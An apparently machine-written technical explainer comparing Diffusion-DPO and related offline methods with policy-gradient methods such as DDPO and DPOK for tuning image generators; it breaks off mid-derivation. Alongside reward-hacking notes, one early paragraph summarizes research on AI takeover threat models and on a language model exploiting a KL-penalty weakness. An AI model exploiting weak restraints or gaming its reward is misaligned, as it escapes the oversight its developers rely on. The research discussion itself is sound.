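# Offline preference optimization and online reinforcement learning for diffusion models: how strongly does each optimize?

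## What do offline and online training of an image generator have in common?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Most such models today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over many small denoising steps. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large set of captioned images. Many then tune it so that people like its pictures better. For example, *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tuned its large base models with Diffusion-DPO, a method that learns from people's choices between pairs of images.

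Offline training uses a fixed set of images made before training starts, usually with human judgments attached. In online training, the current model or a very recent version of it generates images during the run, and a reward function scores each one. The two differ considerably in cost and code, but in theory most of these methods optimize the same objective.

### Pretraining as imitation

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out how pretraining works. Take an image x₀ from the dataset, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

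xₜ = aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ²) ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so xₜ runs from a slightly grainy picture to pure static. The network receives xₜ, the step t and the prompt c, and predicts the noise that went in. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, steps and noise draws:

L = E ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

Many clean images could have led to the same noisy image xₜ, so the network cannot recover the noise exactly. Its best prediction is the average of all the noise that might have produced xₜ. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the image is clean. Flow-matching models, a newer variety, predict a velocity from noise toward image instead of the noise, but their loss is also a squared error on dataset images.

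Nothing in this loss refers to beauty or to whether the picture fits its prompt well. It measures only how well the network removes noise from images in the dataset. There is also a more formal reason to call this imitation, and it needs the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = E over x drawn from p of log( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence KL(p ‖ q) is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions match, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. With suitable weights on the steps, the denoising loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the training images. Minimizing that negative log-probability is equivalent to minimizing KL(data ‖ model). Because the data distribution comes first, the penalty becomes very large wherever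 the model assigns almost no probability to something in the dataset. Pretraining therefore favours covering everything in the dataset, including badly framed snapshots.

Developers can improve an image generator by continuing to train it on better pictures, but the model is still learning to imitate examples. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from reinforcement learning in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data, while reinforcement learning makes the reward the objective.

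### From choices to a reward

The usual raw material for tuning is the preference pair: two images for one prompt, of which a person has picked one as the winner. To turn such choices into a score, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that every image x has some hidden reward r(c, x) for the prompt c, and that the chance of image A beating image B depends only on the gap:

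P(A beats B) = σ( r(c, A) − r(c, B) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

When two images for the same prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward image has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every image's reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the preference model determines only the differences between rewards.

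A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Training minimizes −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) over a collection of pairs, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The gradient is largest for pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order and becomes small once the winner scores clearly higher. For images, developers usually start from a network that already relates pictures to text, such as CLIP or BLIP. Well-known image reward models include ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. A reward can also come from a rule, such as using an object detector to check whether the image contains three apples.

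The human choices are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two language-model projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data is a proxy for what people want, and a generator can score well on it without producing what they want.

### The shared objective

Korbak and colleagues show that a language model trained only to maximize expected reward would, at the optimum, put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for first place. This holds even if the reward is flawless. An image generator at that optimum would produce the same picture every time for a given prompt, if no images tie.

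The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. For a tuned model p and reference model p_ref, the objective for each prompt is

J(p) = E over x drawn from p of r(c, x) − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

A larger coefficient β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. The tuned model now comes first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the order in pretraining. In this order, the divergence grows a lot when the tuned model produces images that the reference model almost never makes, but only a little when it drops images that the reference model does make. If the tuned model kept only images that account for half of the reference model's probability, in their original proportions, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas KL(p_ref ‖ p) would be infinite. The penalty therefore discourages strange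 images more than it protects variety.

The best p has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation for language models, and it carries over unchanged. For one prompt:

1. Write the KL divergence as an average, so that J(p) becomes the expectation under p of r − β log(p / p_ref).
2. Divide by −β. Maximizing J is then the same as minimizing the expectation of log(p / p_ref) − r/β.
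3. Move the reward inside the logarithm, which gives log( p / (p_ref · exp(r/β)) ). The denominator is positive but does not add up to one over all images. Call its total Z, and define p* = p_ref · exp(r/β) / Z.
4. The quantity to minimize is now KL(p ‖ p*) − log Z. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The solution is therefore

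p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(c, x)/β ) / Z(c)

This is the tilted distribution, meaning the reference distribution with each image's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Uehara and colleagues state the same result for diffusion models, writing α for β.

The same formula can describe weak or strong optimization, depending on β. Suppose the reference model draws hands correctly in 10% of its images for some prompt, and the reward is 1 for correct hands and 0 otherwise. The tilted distribution then has correct hands in 11% of images with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. An image with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. According to Lai and colleagues, in practice a small β reduces diversity and increases the risk of reward hacking, in which the score rises while real quality falls, and a large β limits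 the gain in reward.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, tuning involves choosing a target distribution and getting the model to approximate it, and either step can fail on its own. The second step is hard because Z is a total over every possible image and can't be computed. Online methods avoid computing Z by sampling from the model and adjusting it. Diffusion-DPO rearranges the formula so that Z cancels when it compares two images for the same prompt.

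### Where the methods part

The derivation assumes that p can be any distribution and that the optimization runs to its end. In practice, the network is finite, and the numbers of updates and images are limited. Two methods with the same p* in theory can therefore end up with quite different distributions. Some popular methods also leave out the KL term, so they don't share this target. Most of the variation comes from where the training images come from, what signal each image carries, and what constrains the model.

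Offline and online methods differ in whose images they use. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) defines offline preference alignment as post-training a diffusion model solely on preference data from before the run. "Online" here refers to the images, not the human judgments, since an online run often relies on a reward model trained earlier on a fixed set of choices. The usual worry about offline data is distribution shift, meaning that the fixed images resemble the model's output less and less as the model changes. Liu and colleagues link this gap to over-optimization and reward hacking.

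Whether training works better on newly generated images or an existing dataset can depend on the method. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares offline and online variants of two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and fairly small generator. Fine-tuning on the preferred images from an existing dataset produced images that beat the original model's in 56% to 81% of comparisons, depending on which of five metrics was used. The online version won only 40% to 59%. The paper's explanation is that the dataset's preferred images were generally better than those the model generated in a few denoising steps. With DPO, newly generated pairs worked better than the existing ones, probably because they matched what the model was currently producing.

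The training signals differ greatly in size. A comparison carries at most one bit about two images, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* points out that most offline methods for diffusion models use only such comparisons. A reward gives one number per image. Policy-gradient methods, which treat each denoising step as a decision, spread that number over all the steps that led to the image. If the reward model is differentiable, it can also supply a gradient, which shows how each pixel should change to raise the score. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning discards the gradient when it uses only the score, and that methods that use the gradient train more efficiently but risk producing high-reward images of lower quality.

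A KL penalty is only one way to limit how far training moves the model. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes an early method that weighted the model's own images by reward and kept the pretraining loss on the original data as an anchor. DDPO, one of the first policy-gradient methods for diffusion models, maximizes the reward with no KL term, while the closely related DPOK adds one. DRaFT, which passes the reward's gradient back through the image, was tested with a KL penalty, early stopping, and scaling down the learned weight changes after training. Scaling worked best against over-optimization.

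Optimization pressure here means how far training pushes a model's outputs toward whatever scores well, and how weakly the objective restrains it. All three differences affect this pressure. Fresh images let the score act on what the model currently produces, a richer signal makes each update more targeted, and a weaker restraint lets the model change more. How much each difference matters has to be tested by experiment.

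Optimization pressure has no standard measure, and the closest one, KL divergence, has known faults. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe optimization pressure as what a budget of K nats of KL divergence limits. In their theoretical model, where the true rewards of possible outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no policy within the budget can gain more than σ√(2K). Two nats therefore allow at most two standard deviations of improvement, and eight nats at most four. This limit on the possible gain does not measure how much pressure a given method applied. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning on language models with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the top scorer. Picking the best of 1,000 answers uses only about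 6 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL to get a similar effect. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has its own reason to separate imitation from optimization. An imitator's outputs follow from its data, while an optimizer produces whatever raises its score, which may resemble nothing that anyone has made. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not take control of humanity and let it die out, because no human has ever had such control and such conduct would be extremely poor imitation.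 Most of the six objections they try to rebut suppose that a subroutine with its own goals could take over the imitator's behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubt that a KL penalty toward an imitative reference model would restrain a very capable agent. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious imitator cannot rule out simple behaviours that its human examples would never show, so the agent can adopt one with only a small KL penalty. Their proof concerns idealized Bayesian imitators. When they tuned a real language model under a KL penalty, it exploited this weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

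## How does Diffusion-DPO learn from a fixed set of preference pairs?

The formula for the tilted distribution gives the best model for a known reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues designed for language models, inverts the formula. It treats the model in training as the best model for some unknown reward, works out that reward, and adjusts the model until the reward agrees with people's choices. Wallace and colleagues extended DPO to image generators in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO. Training needs only the preference pairs, the model and a frozen copy of it, not a separate reward model.

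### From choices to denoising errors

Solving the formula for the reward gives, for any model p,

r(c, x) = β log( p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β log Z(c)

Lai and colleagues call this the implicit reward. An image has a high implicit reward if the model in training is more likely to produce it than the reference model is. The Z term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

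P(winner beats loser) = σ( β log( p(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ) − β log( p(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ) )

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset. It is the same loss developers use to fit a reward model, except that the scores come from the generator itself.

A language model can evaluate this loss directly, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can't compute an image's probability this directly, because it reaches an image x₀ through a long chain of noisier images, from x_T down to x₁, and countless chains can end in the same image. The image's probability is the total over all of these chains. Solving a differential equation for each image also gives its probability, but this takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

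Lai and colleagues derive a loss that avoids this calculation. The derivation has five steps:

1. Move from images to chains. Assign the reward to the whole chain, and penalize the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over chains. The tilted formula still holds, and the implicit reward becomes the log-ratio of the chain's probabilities. The divergence over chains is never smaller than the divergence over finished images, so this restraint is at least as strict as the original.
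2. Average over the unseen chains. The dataset holds only finished images, so the winner's reward becomes an average over the chains by which the model could have produced it. Such chains are hard to sample, and each can have 100 to 1,000 steps.
3. Move the average outside the loss. The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss of the average. Training can minimize this upper bound instead.
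4. Use one step at a time. The log-ratio for a chain is a sum over its steps. By the same inequality, one can pick a single step t at random and multiply its term by the number of steps T.
5. Replace the model's chains with noised images. Rather than sample chains that lead to the winner, add noise to the winner, as in pretraining.

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step as approximating the model's denoising process with the noising process. This approximation makes the method practical, but the result is no longer strictly an upper bound on the loss from step 2.

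Each denoising step draws from a bell curve, so its log-probability is a squared error up to constants. What remains is a comparison of four denoising errors, in the form that Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) use in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Write d_w and d_l for the tuned model's errors on the noised winner and loser, and d_w^ref and d_l^ref for the reference model's errors on the same inputs. Then

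m = (d_w^ref − d_w) − (d_l^ref − d_l)

L = −log σ( s · m ), with s = β T ω

The margin m is the tuned model's improvement over the reference model on the winner, minus its improvement on the loser. The factor ω can give some noise levels more influence than others, but developers typically set it to a constant, according to *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

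One update therefore looks much like an update in pretraining. The program takes a prompt with its two images, picks a noise level, adds noise to both images, runs both networks on each, and computes the loss from the four errors. *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adopts Diffusion-DPO's standard settings for Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2,000 updates, a batch of 2,048 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁸. Pick-a-Pic v2 contains about 900,000 pairs from 58,000 prompts, according to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026), so a run with these settings passes over the dataset four or five times. Full training of SDXL, a larger generator, takes thousands of GPU hours, according to Yang, Kim and colleagues.

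### How the loss slows itself down

The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is

∇L = s · σ(−s·m) · ( ∇d_w − ∇d_l )

Because training moves against the gradient, the first term in the brackets lowers the model's denoising error on the winner, as ordinary imitation of the winner would, and the second raises its error on the loser. The reference model's errors are fixed and affect only the factor in front, σ(−s·m), which scales both terms equally. This factor is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the loser is preferred to the winner.

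Suppose s is 2,000, as it would be with β = 2, 1,000 steps and ω = 1. Suppose also that each error is averaged over all the numbers in the noise, and that both networks start with an error of 0.100 on both images. The table shows the starting point and three possible results of training. The logit is s·m.

| | Winner's error | Loser's error | Logit | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
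| Winner better, loser worse | 0.099 | 0.101 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Both worse | 0.101 | 0.103 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Both better | 0.097 | 0.099 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

In the second row, each error has changed by only 1%, but the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. If the bracketed term has kept its size, the pair now contributes about 28 times less to the gradient than at first. The reference model restrains training through this drop in weight, since the loss contains no separate penalty for distance from the reference. β controls how quickly the weight drops as the margin grows. With s at 200 instead of 2,000, the margin would have to reach 0.02 instead of 0.002 before the weight fell as far, so a smaller β lets the model move further on each pair.

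The numerical value of β means little on its own. Kang and colleagues use 5,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while another group uses 2 for a video model, presumably because some programs include the number of steps in β.

The optimizer reduces how much training slows as the pairs' weights shrink. Jiang and colleagues train Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, AdamW largely cancels the slowdown. The pairs that the model still ranks wrongly still gain influence relative to the others.

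The weight also never reaches zero. At a logit of 8 it is about 0.0003, which still gives a small push in the same direction. Whether training has a natural stopping point depends on the labels. If 73% of annotators prefer image A to image B and the dataset reflects this split, the average loss is lowest at a logit of 1, where the implicit reward also gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If every label for the pair favours A, the loss keeps falling however large the logit grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap, and no finite β can keep the model near its reference when the gap is infinite. The theoretical equivalence between DPO and the KL-penalized objective therefore gives little protection against drift from the reference when each pair has a single label and the network is large enough to memorize it.

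Jiang and colleagues show this kind of failure in a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in a plane, labelled four clusters as preferred, and applied Diffusion-DPO to random pairs. The tuned model did not match the ideal distribution, and with long training it overfitted and collapsed onto a few of the clusters.

### Only the difference counts

The last three rows of the table have the same loss and weight because the loss depends on the errors only through m. In one of these rows, the model fits the winner worse than before training, and in another it has become better at producing the loser. Diffusion-DPO's objective gives both outcomes the same loss as the intended one.

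In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with standard Diffusion-DPO and tracked the errors on winners and losers over 2,000 updates. The margin between them widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on.

Their explanation starts with how one small update changes the winner's error. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two errors. To first order, the change is proportional to

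−( ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l )

The first term always lowers the winner's error, but the second raises it whenever the two gradients point in similar directions, because making the model worse at the loser then also makes it worse at the winner. For example, if the loser's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the winner's and is 1.2 times as long, the winner's error goes up. Two pictures of the same subject can easily have gradients that similar. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) gives the same analysis for Flow-DPO, a flow-matching counterpart used there for text-to-video models. In that analysis, the probability of the preferred video can fall when the two videos are similar and the loser's gradient is larger.

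Fu and colleagues repair this by shrinking the loser's gradient. Their method multiplies it by

λ = (1 − μ) ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

where μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the push from the loser already helps the winner and needs no limit. With gradients over all the network's weights, the rule would guarantee, to first order, that no update worsens the winner. Computing those gradients separately for each image costs too much, so in practice the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output and relies on μ to cover the discrepancy. The guarantee is therefore approximate. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* takes a different route and adds a penalty that switches on when the tuned model does worse than the reference model on the winner.

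The opposite failure also occurs, and losing images become more likely. In *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, Wu, Huang and colleagues measured this in D3PO, a method related to Diffusion-DPO in which the model generates its own pairs and a reward function picks the winner. They used an aesthetic score, ImageReward and how well the image file compresses as rewards in separate runs, and in all three the tuned model's probability of producing the loser kept rising relative to the reference model's. They worry that a model trained this way could become more likely to produce distorted or violent images that people had rejected.

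RDPO adds a penalty when the tuned model assigns the losing image more probability than the reference model does. On prompts about animals, the penalty raised the aesthetic score from 7.28 to 7.80 and ImageReward from 1.39 to 1.48, while HPSv2 fell from 28.57 to 28.42. The experiment shows that this failure can happen with a DPO-style loss, but because D3PO uses fresh images, it doesn't show how often the failure happens with a fixed dataset.

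When both images in a pair become less probable, other images must become more probable, and the loss does not specify which ones. The clearest measurements of this shift come from language models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracked Pythia-410M, a small language model, during DPO on human preferences. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers could both fall while the gap between them widened, and probability concentrated on outputs to which the model already gave high probability. This report has no comparable measurement for image generators, whose probabilities are much harder to compute.

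A model could improve even as its error on the winners rises, because each winner is only the better of two generated images and the model could improve by moving away from both. Kang and colleagues saw prediction errors grow in runs that let the model move further from its starting point, and moderate movement went with better scores. When the errors grew without limit, the images got worse. The winner's error is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is still necessary to look at the images.

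### Training on images the model no longer makes

Distribution shift affects this loss directly, because errors on the dataset's images provide little information about the different images the tuned model generates. Reinforcement-learning researchers call training data "off-policy" when it comes from something other than the current model.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, studied this off-policy bias in video generators. In an extreme case, they took the winners from HunyuanVideo, a strong model, and the losers from CogVideoX-2B, the weaker model they were training. The labels were plausible because HunyuanVideo's videos were generally better, but CogVideoX-2B would almost never have produced the winners. During training, the probabilities of winners and losers fell together, with little gap between them early on, and the optimization was unstable. The winners were too far from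 what CogVideoX-2B could produce for their higher quality to make them better training data.

The approximation in step 5 of the derivation adds to this problem. It assumes that noising an image gives much the same chain as the model's own denoising, an assumption that is less accurate where the model fits the image poorly. Yang, Tan and colleagues compared noise levels in a process of 1,000 steps. Between steps 0 and 100, where the video is almost clean, the model's probabilities fluctuated and often fell for both winners and losers. Between steps 500 and 600, the probabilities were stable and clearly separated. Between steps 900 and 1,000, where the video is close to pure noise, both rose but stayed near each other, so the model learned little from comparing winners with losers.

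Their remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution, p, using samples from another, q. It weights each sample by p/q, so data that the current model would rarely produce counts for less. Their simpler method, DPO-C&M, multiplies the Diffusion-DPO loss at each denoising step by such a ratio, clipped to a range around 1. The full method, SDPO, puts a clipped inverse ratio inside the sigmoid. This ratio acts like a β that grows where the model fits the data poorly, so the sigmoid starts shrinking the updates sooner. Clipping keeps extreme ratios from destabilizing training, but it also makes the correction partial, although the paper describes it as full.

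The table gives scores on VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality and fidelity to the prompt. CogVideoX-2B scored 80.91 before tuning.

| Method | After 500 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 81.16 | 67.28 |
| DPO-C&M | 81.37 | 81.46 |
| SDPO | 81.53 | 81.68 |

The differences at 500 updates were small. By 1,000, Diffusion-DPO had collapsed well below the untuned model, but the other two had not. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, annotators ranked SDPO's video first among four methods 67% of the time. The baseline used a β of 2, close to Diffusion-DPO's best-scoring value of 1, so it was not obviously unfair. Restricting Diffusion-DPO to timesteps 400 to 700 made its scores steadier, but the model still eventually collapsed, so unhelpful noise levels cannot be the whole cause.

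The video result shows that offline training can fail badly, but it does not establish how soon an image model would collapse in ordinary use. The video runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 2,000 times the usual rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Learning rates are not directly comparable across models, but the gap is too large to infer that timing from the video runs.

### Changing the reference, the noise levels or the labels

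Kang and colleagues addressed the opposite problem. In their runs, ordinary Diffusion-DPO stayed close to the pretrained model and often changed its pictures only subtly. Two simple ways of making training change the model more did not help. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ made the model collapse, and the average PickScore fell from 21.36 to 19.75. Lowering β from 5,000 to 1,000 gave an average PickScore of 21.26.

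They replaced the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, for example every 32 updates. Each replacement makes the two models identical, so every logit returns to 0 and every weight to 0.5, and the model can move again from its new position. With no other limit, the reference model drifted too far from the pretrained one, prediction errors grew, and image quality broke down. This happened sooner when the replacements were more frequent.

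The remedy was to estimate how far the reference model had diverged from the pretrained model, using some of the winners in each batch, and to stop replacing the reference model once the estimate passed a threshold. With this limit, reference updates alone raised PickScore to 21.88 and ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.58. The complete method beat Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons on average, depending on the set of prompts. Reward models made all these judgments, so the results show that the extra movement raised automatic scores, which is weaker evidence than human preference.

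The complete method also puts more weight on the noisiest steps, where generation begins and the picture's layout takes shape. Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward was weaker and less accurate at these steps. Adding the new weighting to reference updates raised PickScore only slightly, from 21.88 to 21.93, and using it alone lowered the score to 21.10. Yang, Tan and colleagues favour the middle steps instead. One group worked with images and the other with video, and their results don't establish which noise levels deserve the most weight in general.

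The labels record which image won but not by how much, so the loss treats a near-tie like an obvious win and pushes the logit upward without limit in both cases. Yang, Kim and colleagues scored the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 with a reward model and found that most had small margins. Many of these pairs differed only in style, so another annotator might well have chosen the other image. They kept 0.5% of the pairs, favouring large margins and clear, varied prompts. On SDXL, annotators preferred the resulting model to one trained on the full dataset by 17%, and training took less than 1% of the GPU hours. Li and colleagues keep all the pairs but estimate the quality gap within each from the track records of the models that made the two images, and their loss requires a larger margin when the estimated gap is larger.

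Diffusion-KTO trains on single images instead of preference pairs, as Kang and colleagues explain, and each image needs only a mark of approval or disapproval. Such marks are easier to collect, for instance from a thumbs-up button. The method replaces the DPO loss with one based on Kahneman–Tversky optimization, named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. The images still come from a fixed dataset, so the model's outputs can become unlike them during training, as can also happen with preference pairs.

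## How do policy gradients train a diffusion model on its own images?

Policy-gradient methods train a diffusion model on images it has just generated, making the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. The reward function only has to return a number for each image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), for example, used a reward based on JPEG file size, which prompts can't control because captions rarely mention it.

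Black and colleagues' DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) uses the probabilities of single denoising steps, which can be computed exactly, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to approximate the probability of a finished image.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each moment, an agent in some state takes an action, and its policy gives the probability of each action. DDPO maps denoising onto this scheme as follows.

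| Part of the process | In a diffusion model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt c, the step t and the current noisy image xₜ |
| Action | The slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ |
| Policy | A bell curve centred on the network's prediction μ_θ(xₜ, t, c), with a fixed standard deviation σₜ |
| Next state | The image just chosen, with the same prompt |
| Reward | r(c, x₀) for the finished image, and zero at every earlier step |

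A model that takes 50 denoising steps therefore makes 50 decisions and receives one score. The gradient of the expected reward takes three steps to derive:

1. Write the expected reward as a total over all possible chains of images, each chain's probability times the reward of its final image.
2. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore an average, over chains that the model itself generates, of the reward times ∇ log p(chain).
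3. A chain's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities and that of the initial noise, which doesn't depend on the network's weights. The logarithm turns the product into a sum.

The result is

∇J = E[ r(c, x₀) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

The program estimates this average by generating images and scoring them. It never needs to know how the reward depends on the pixels.

Each step samples from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ, so log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) equals −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ‖² / (2σₜ²) plus a constant. The difference xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ is the noise the sampler added at that step, which also provides exploration. If the final image has a positive weight, the update moves μ_θ toward the sampled xₜ₋₁, and a negative weight moves it away. The update therefore resembles a weighted denoising loss on the model's own sampling chains.

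Raw rewards work poorly as weights. If they are all positive, training moves the model's prediction toward every image, and better images are favored only because they move it further. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes its estimates much less noisy. Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image and used that prediction as the baseline. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this baseline raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

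### Reusing images and clipping the update

The formula holds only for images from the current weights, so strictly one batch of images allows one update. Generating images is expensive, and developers want more from each batch. DDPO generates 256 images, splits them into four groups and makes one update with each. After the initial update, the images come from slightly outdated weights. The correction is an importance ratio for each step, the same device that some offline methods use against distribution shift:

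ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Here p_old is the model that generated the images. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ much, so DDPO borrows clipping from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With A for the advantage, meaning the reward after normalization, training maximizes the average of

min( ρₜ A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

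The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. If the advantage is positive, the expression stops growing and its gradient disappears once the model has made that denoising step more likely by a fraction ε. For a negative advantage, the gradient disappears once the step has become less likely by the same fraction. If the step's probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves the gradient, so training can correct it. Black and colleagues needed an ε of 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning, and Fan and colleagues use the same value.

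Clipping restrains the model less than that number suggests, because it limits change from the model that generated the current batch, not total distance from the pretrained model. Each new batch comes from a new model, so small permitted changes can add up. As an illustration, if each of 1,000 rounds made each of 50 denoising steps 0.01% more likely, the probability of the whole chain would grow by a factor of about 148, though in practice no exact chain recurs from round to round. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the current model is identical to the one that generated the batch and every ratio is exactly 1.

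The learning rate limits every update, including the first. DDPO's rate is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the usual 10⁻⁸ for Diffusion-DPO on a generator of the same design. DDPO's optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. In a run of 50,000 images, DDPO makes about 780 updates, so a weight could move by up to 0.008. Diffusion-DPO's usual 2,000 updates allow about 0.00002. The usual settings therefore give the online method far more room to change the weights. The ratio of nearly 400 doesn't measure how much the two models' images differ, because both figures are upper limits and noisy updates partly cancel.

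### DPOK's penalty for leaving the reference model

DDPO has no KL term, so Black and colleagues inspected the saved models and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. DPOK adds a KL penalty to much the same policy gradient.

As in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, the penalty applies to whole chains rather than finished images. Fan and colleagues compute it as a sum of the divergences at each denoising step. For two bell curves with the same spread, the divergence at one step is simply

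‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2σₜ²)

The penalty thus compares the two networks' predictions on the noisy images that the tuned model actually visits.

DPOK also leaves out part of the penalty's gradient to save computation. The model could reduce the total divergence by predicting more like the reference model at the noisy images it reaches, or by choosing early steps that lead to noisy images on which the two models already agree. DPOK keeps only the gradient for the first of these. Fan and colleagues report that this works well in practice, but the method no longer follows the exact gradient of its objective.

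Their settings weight the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 0.001 in the formula for the tilted distribution. At that β, a reward advantage of only 0.01 would multiply one image's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. A run of 20,000 images presumably ends long before the model reaches such an extreme distribution, so the run's length and learning rate also affect how strongly it optimizes. The penalty still made a visible difference in a test on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", where some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes without it.

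Black and colleagues later ran DDPO without a penalty on DPOK's four main prompts and got higher scores than DPOK after the same 20,000 images. But they also used a learning rate 30 times DPOK's and trained one model on all four prompts rather than one per prompt, so the comparison can't show how much the penalty lowers the reward.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Flow-matching models are harder to train with policy gradients because their usual sampler starts from random noise and then adds no more. It follows the predicted velocity v by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt, from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0 (clean image). Each noisy image therefore has exactly one successor. The policy is no longer a bell curve, so the importance ratio takes a lot of computation, and exploration comes only from the choice of starting noise.

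Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds random noise throughout. The replacement has to preserve the model's marginals, meaning the distribution of noisy images at each time t. Otherwise the model would produce different images before any training had happened. The construction goes as follows:

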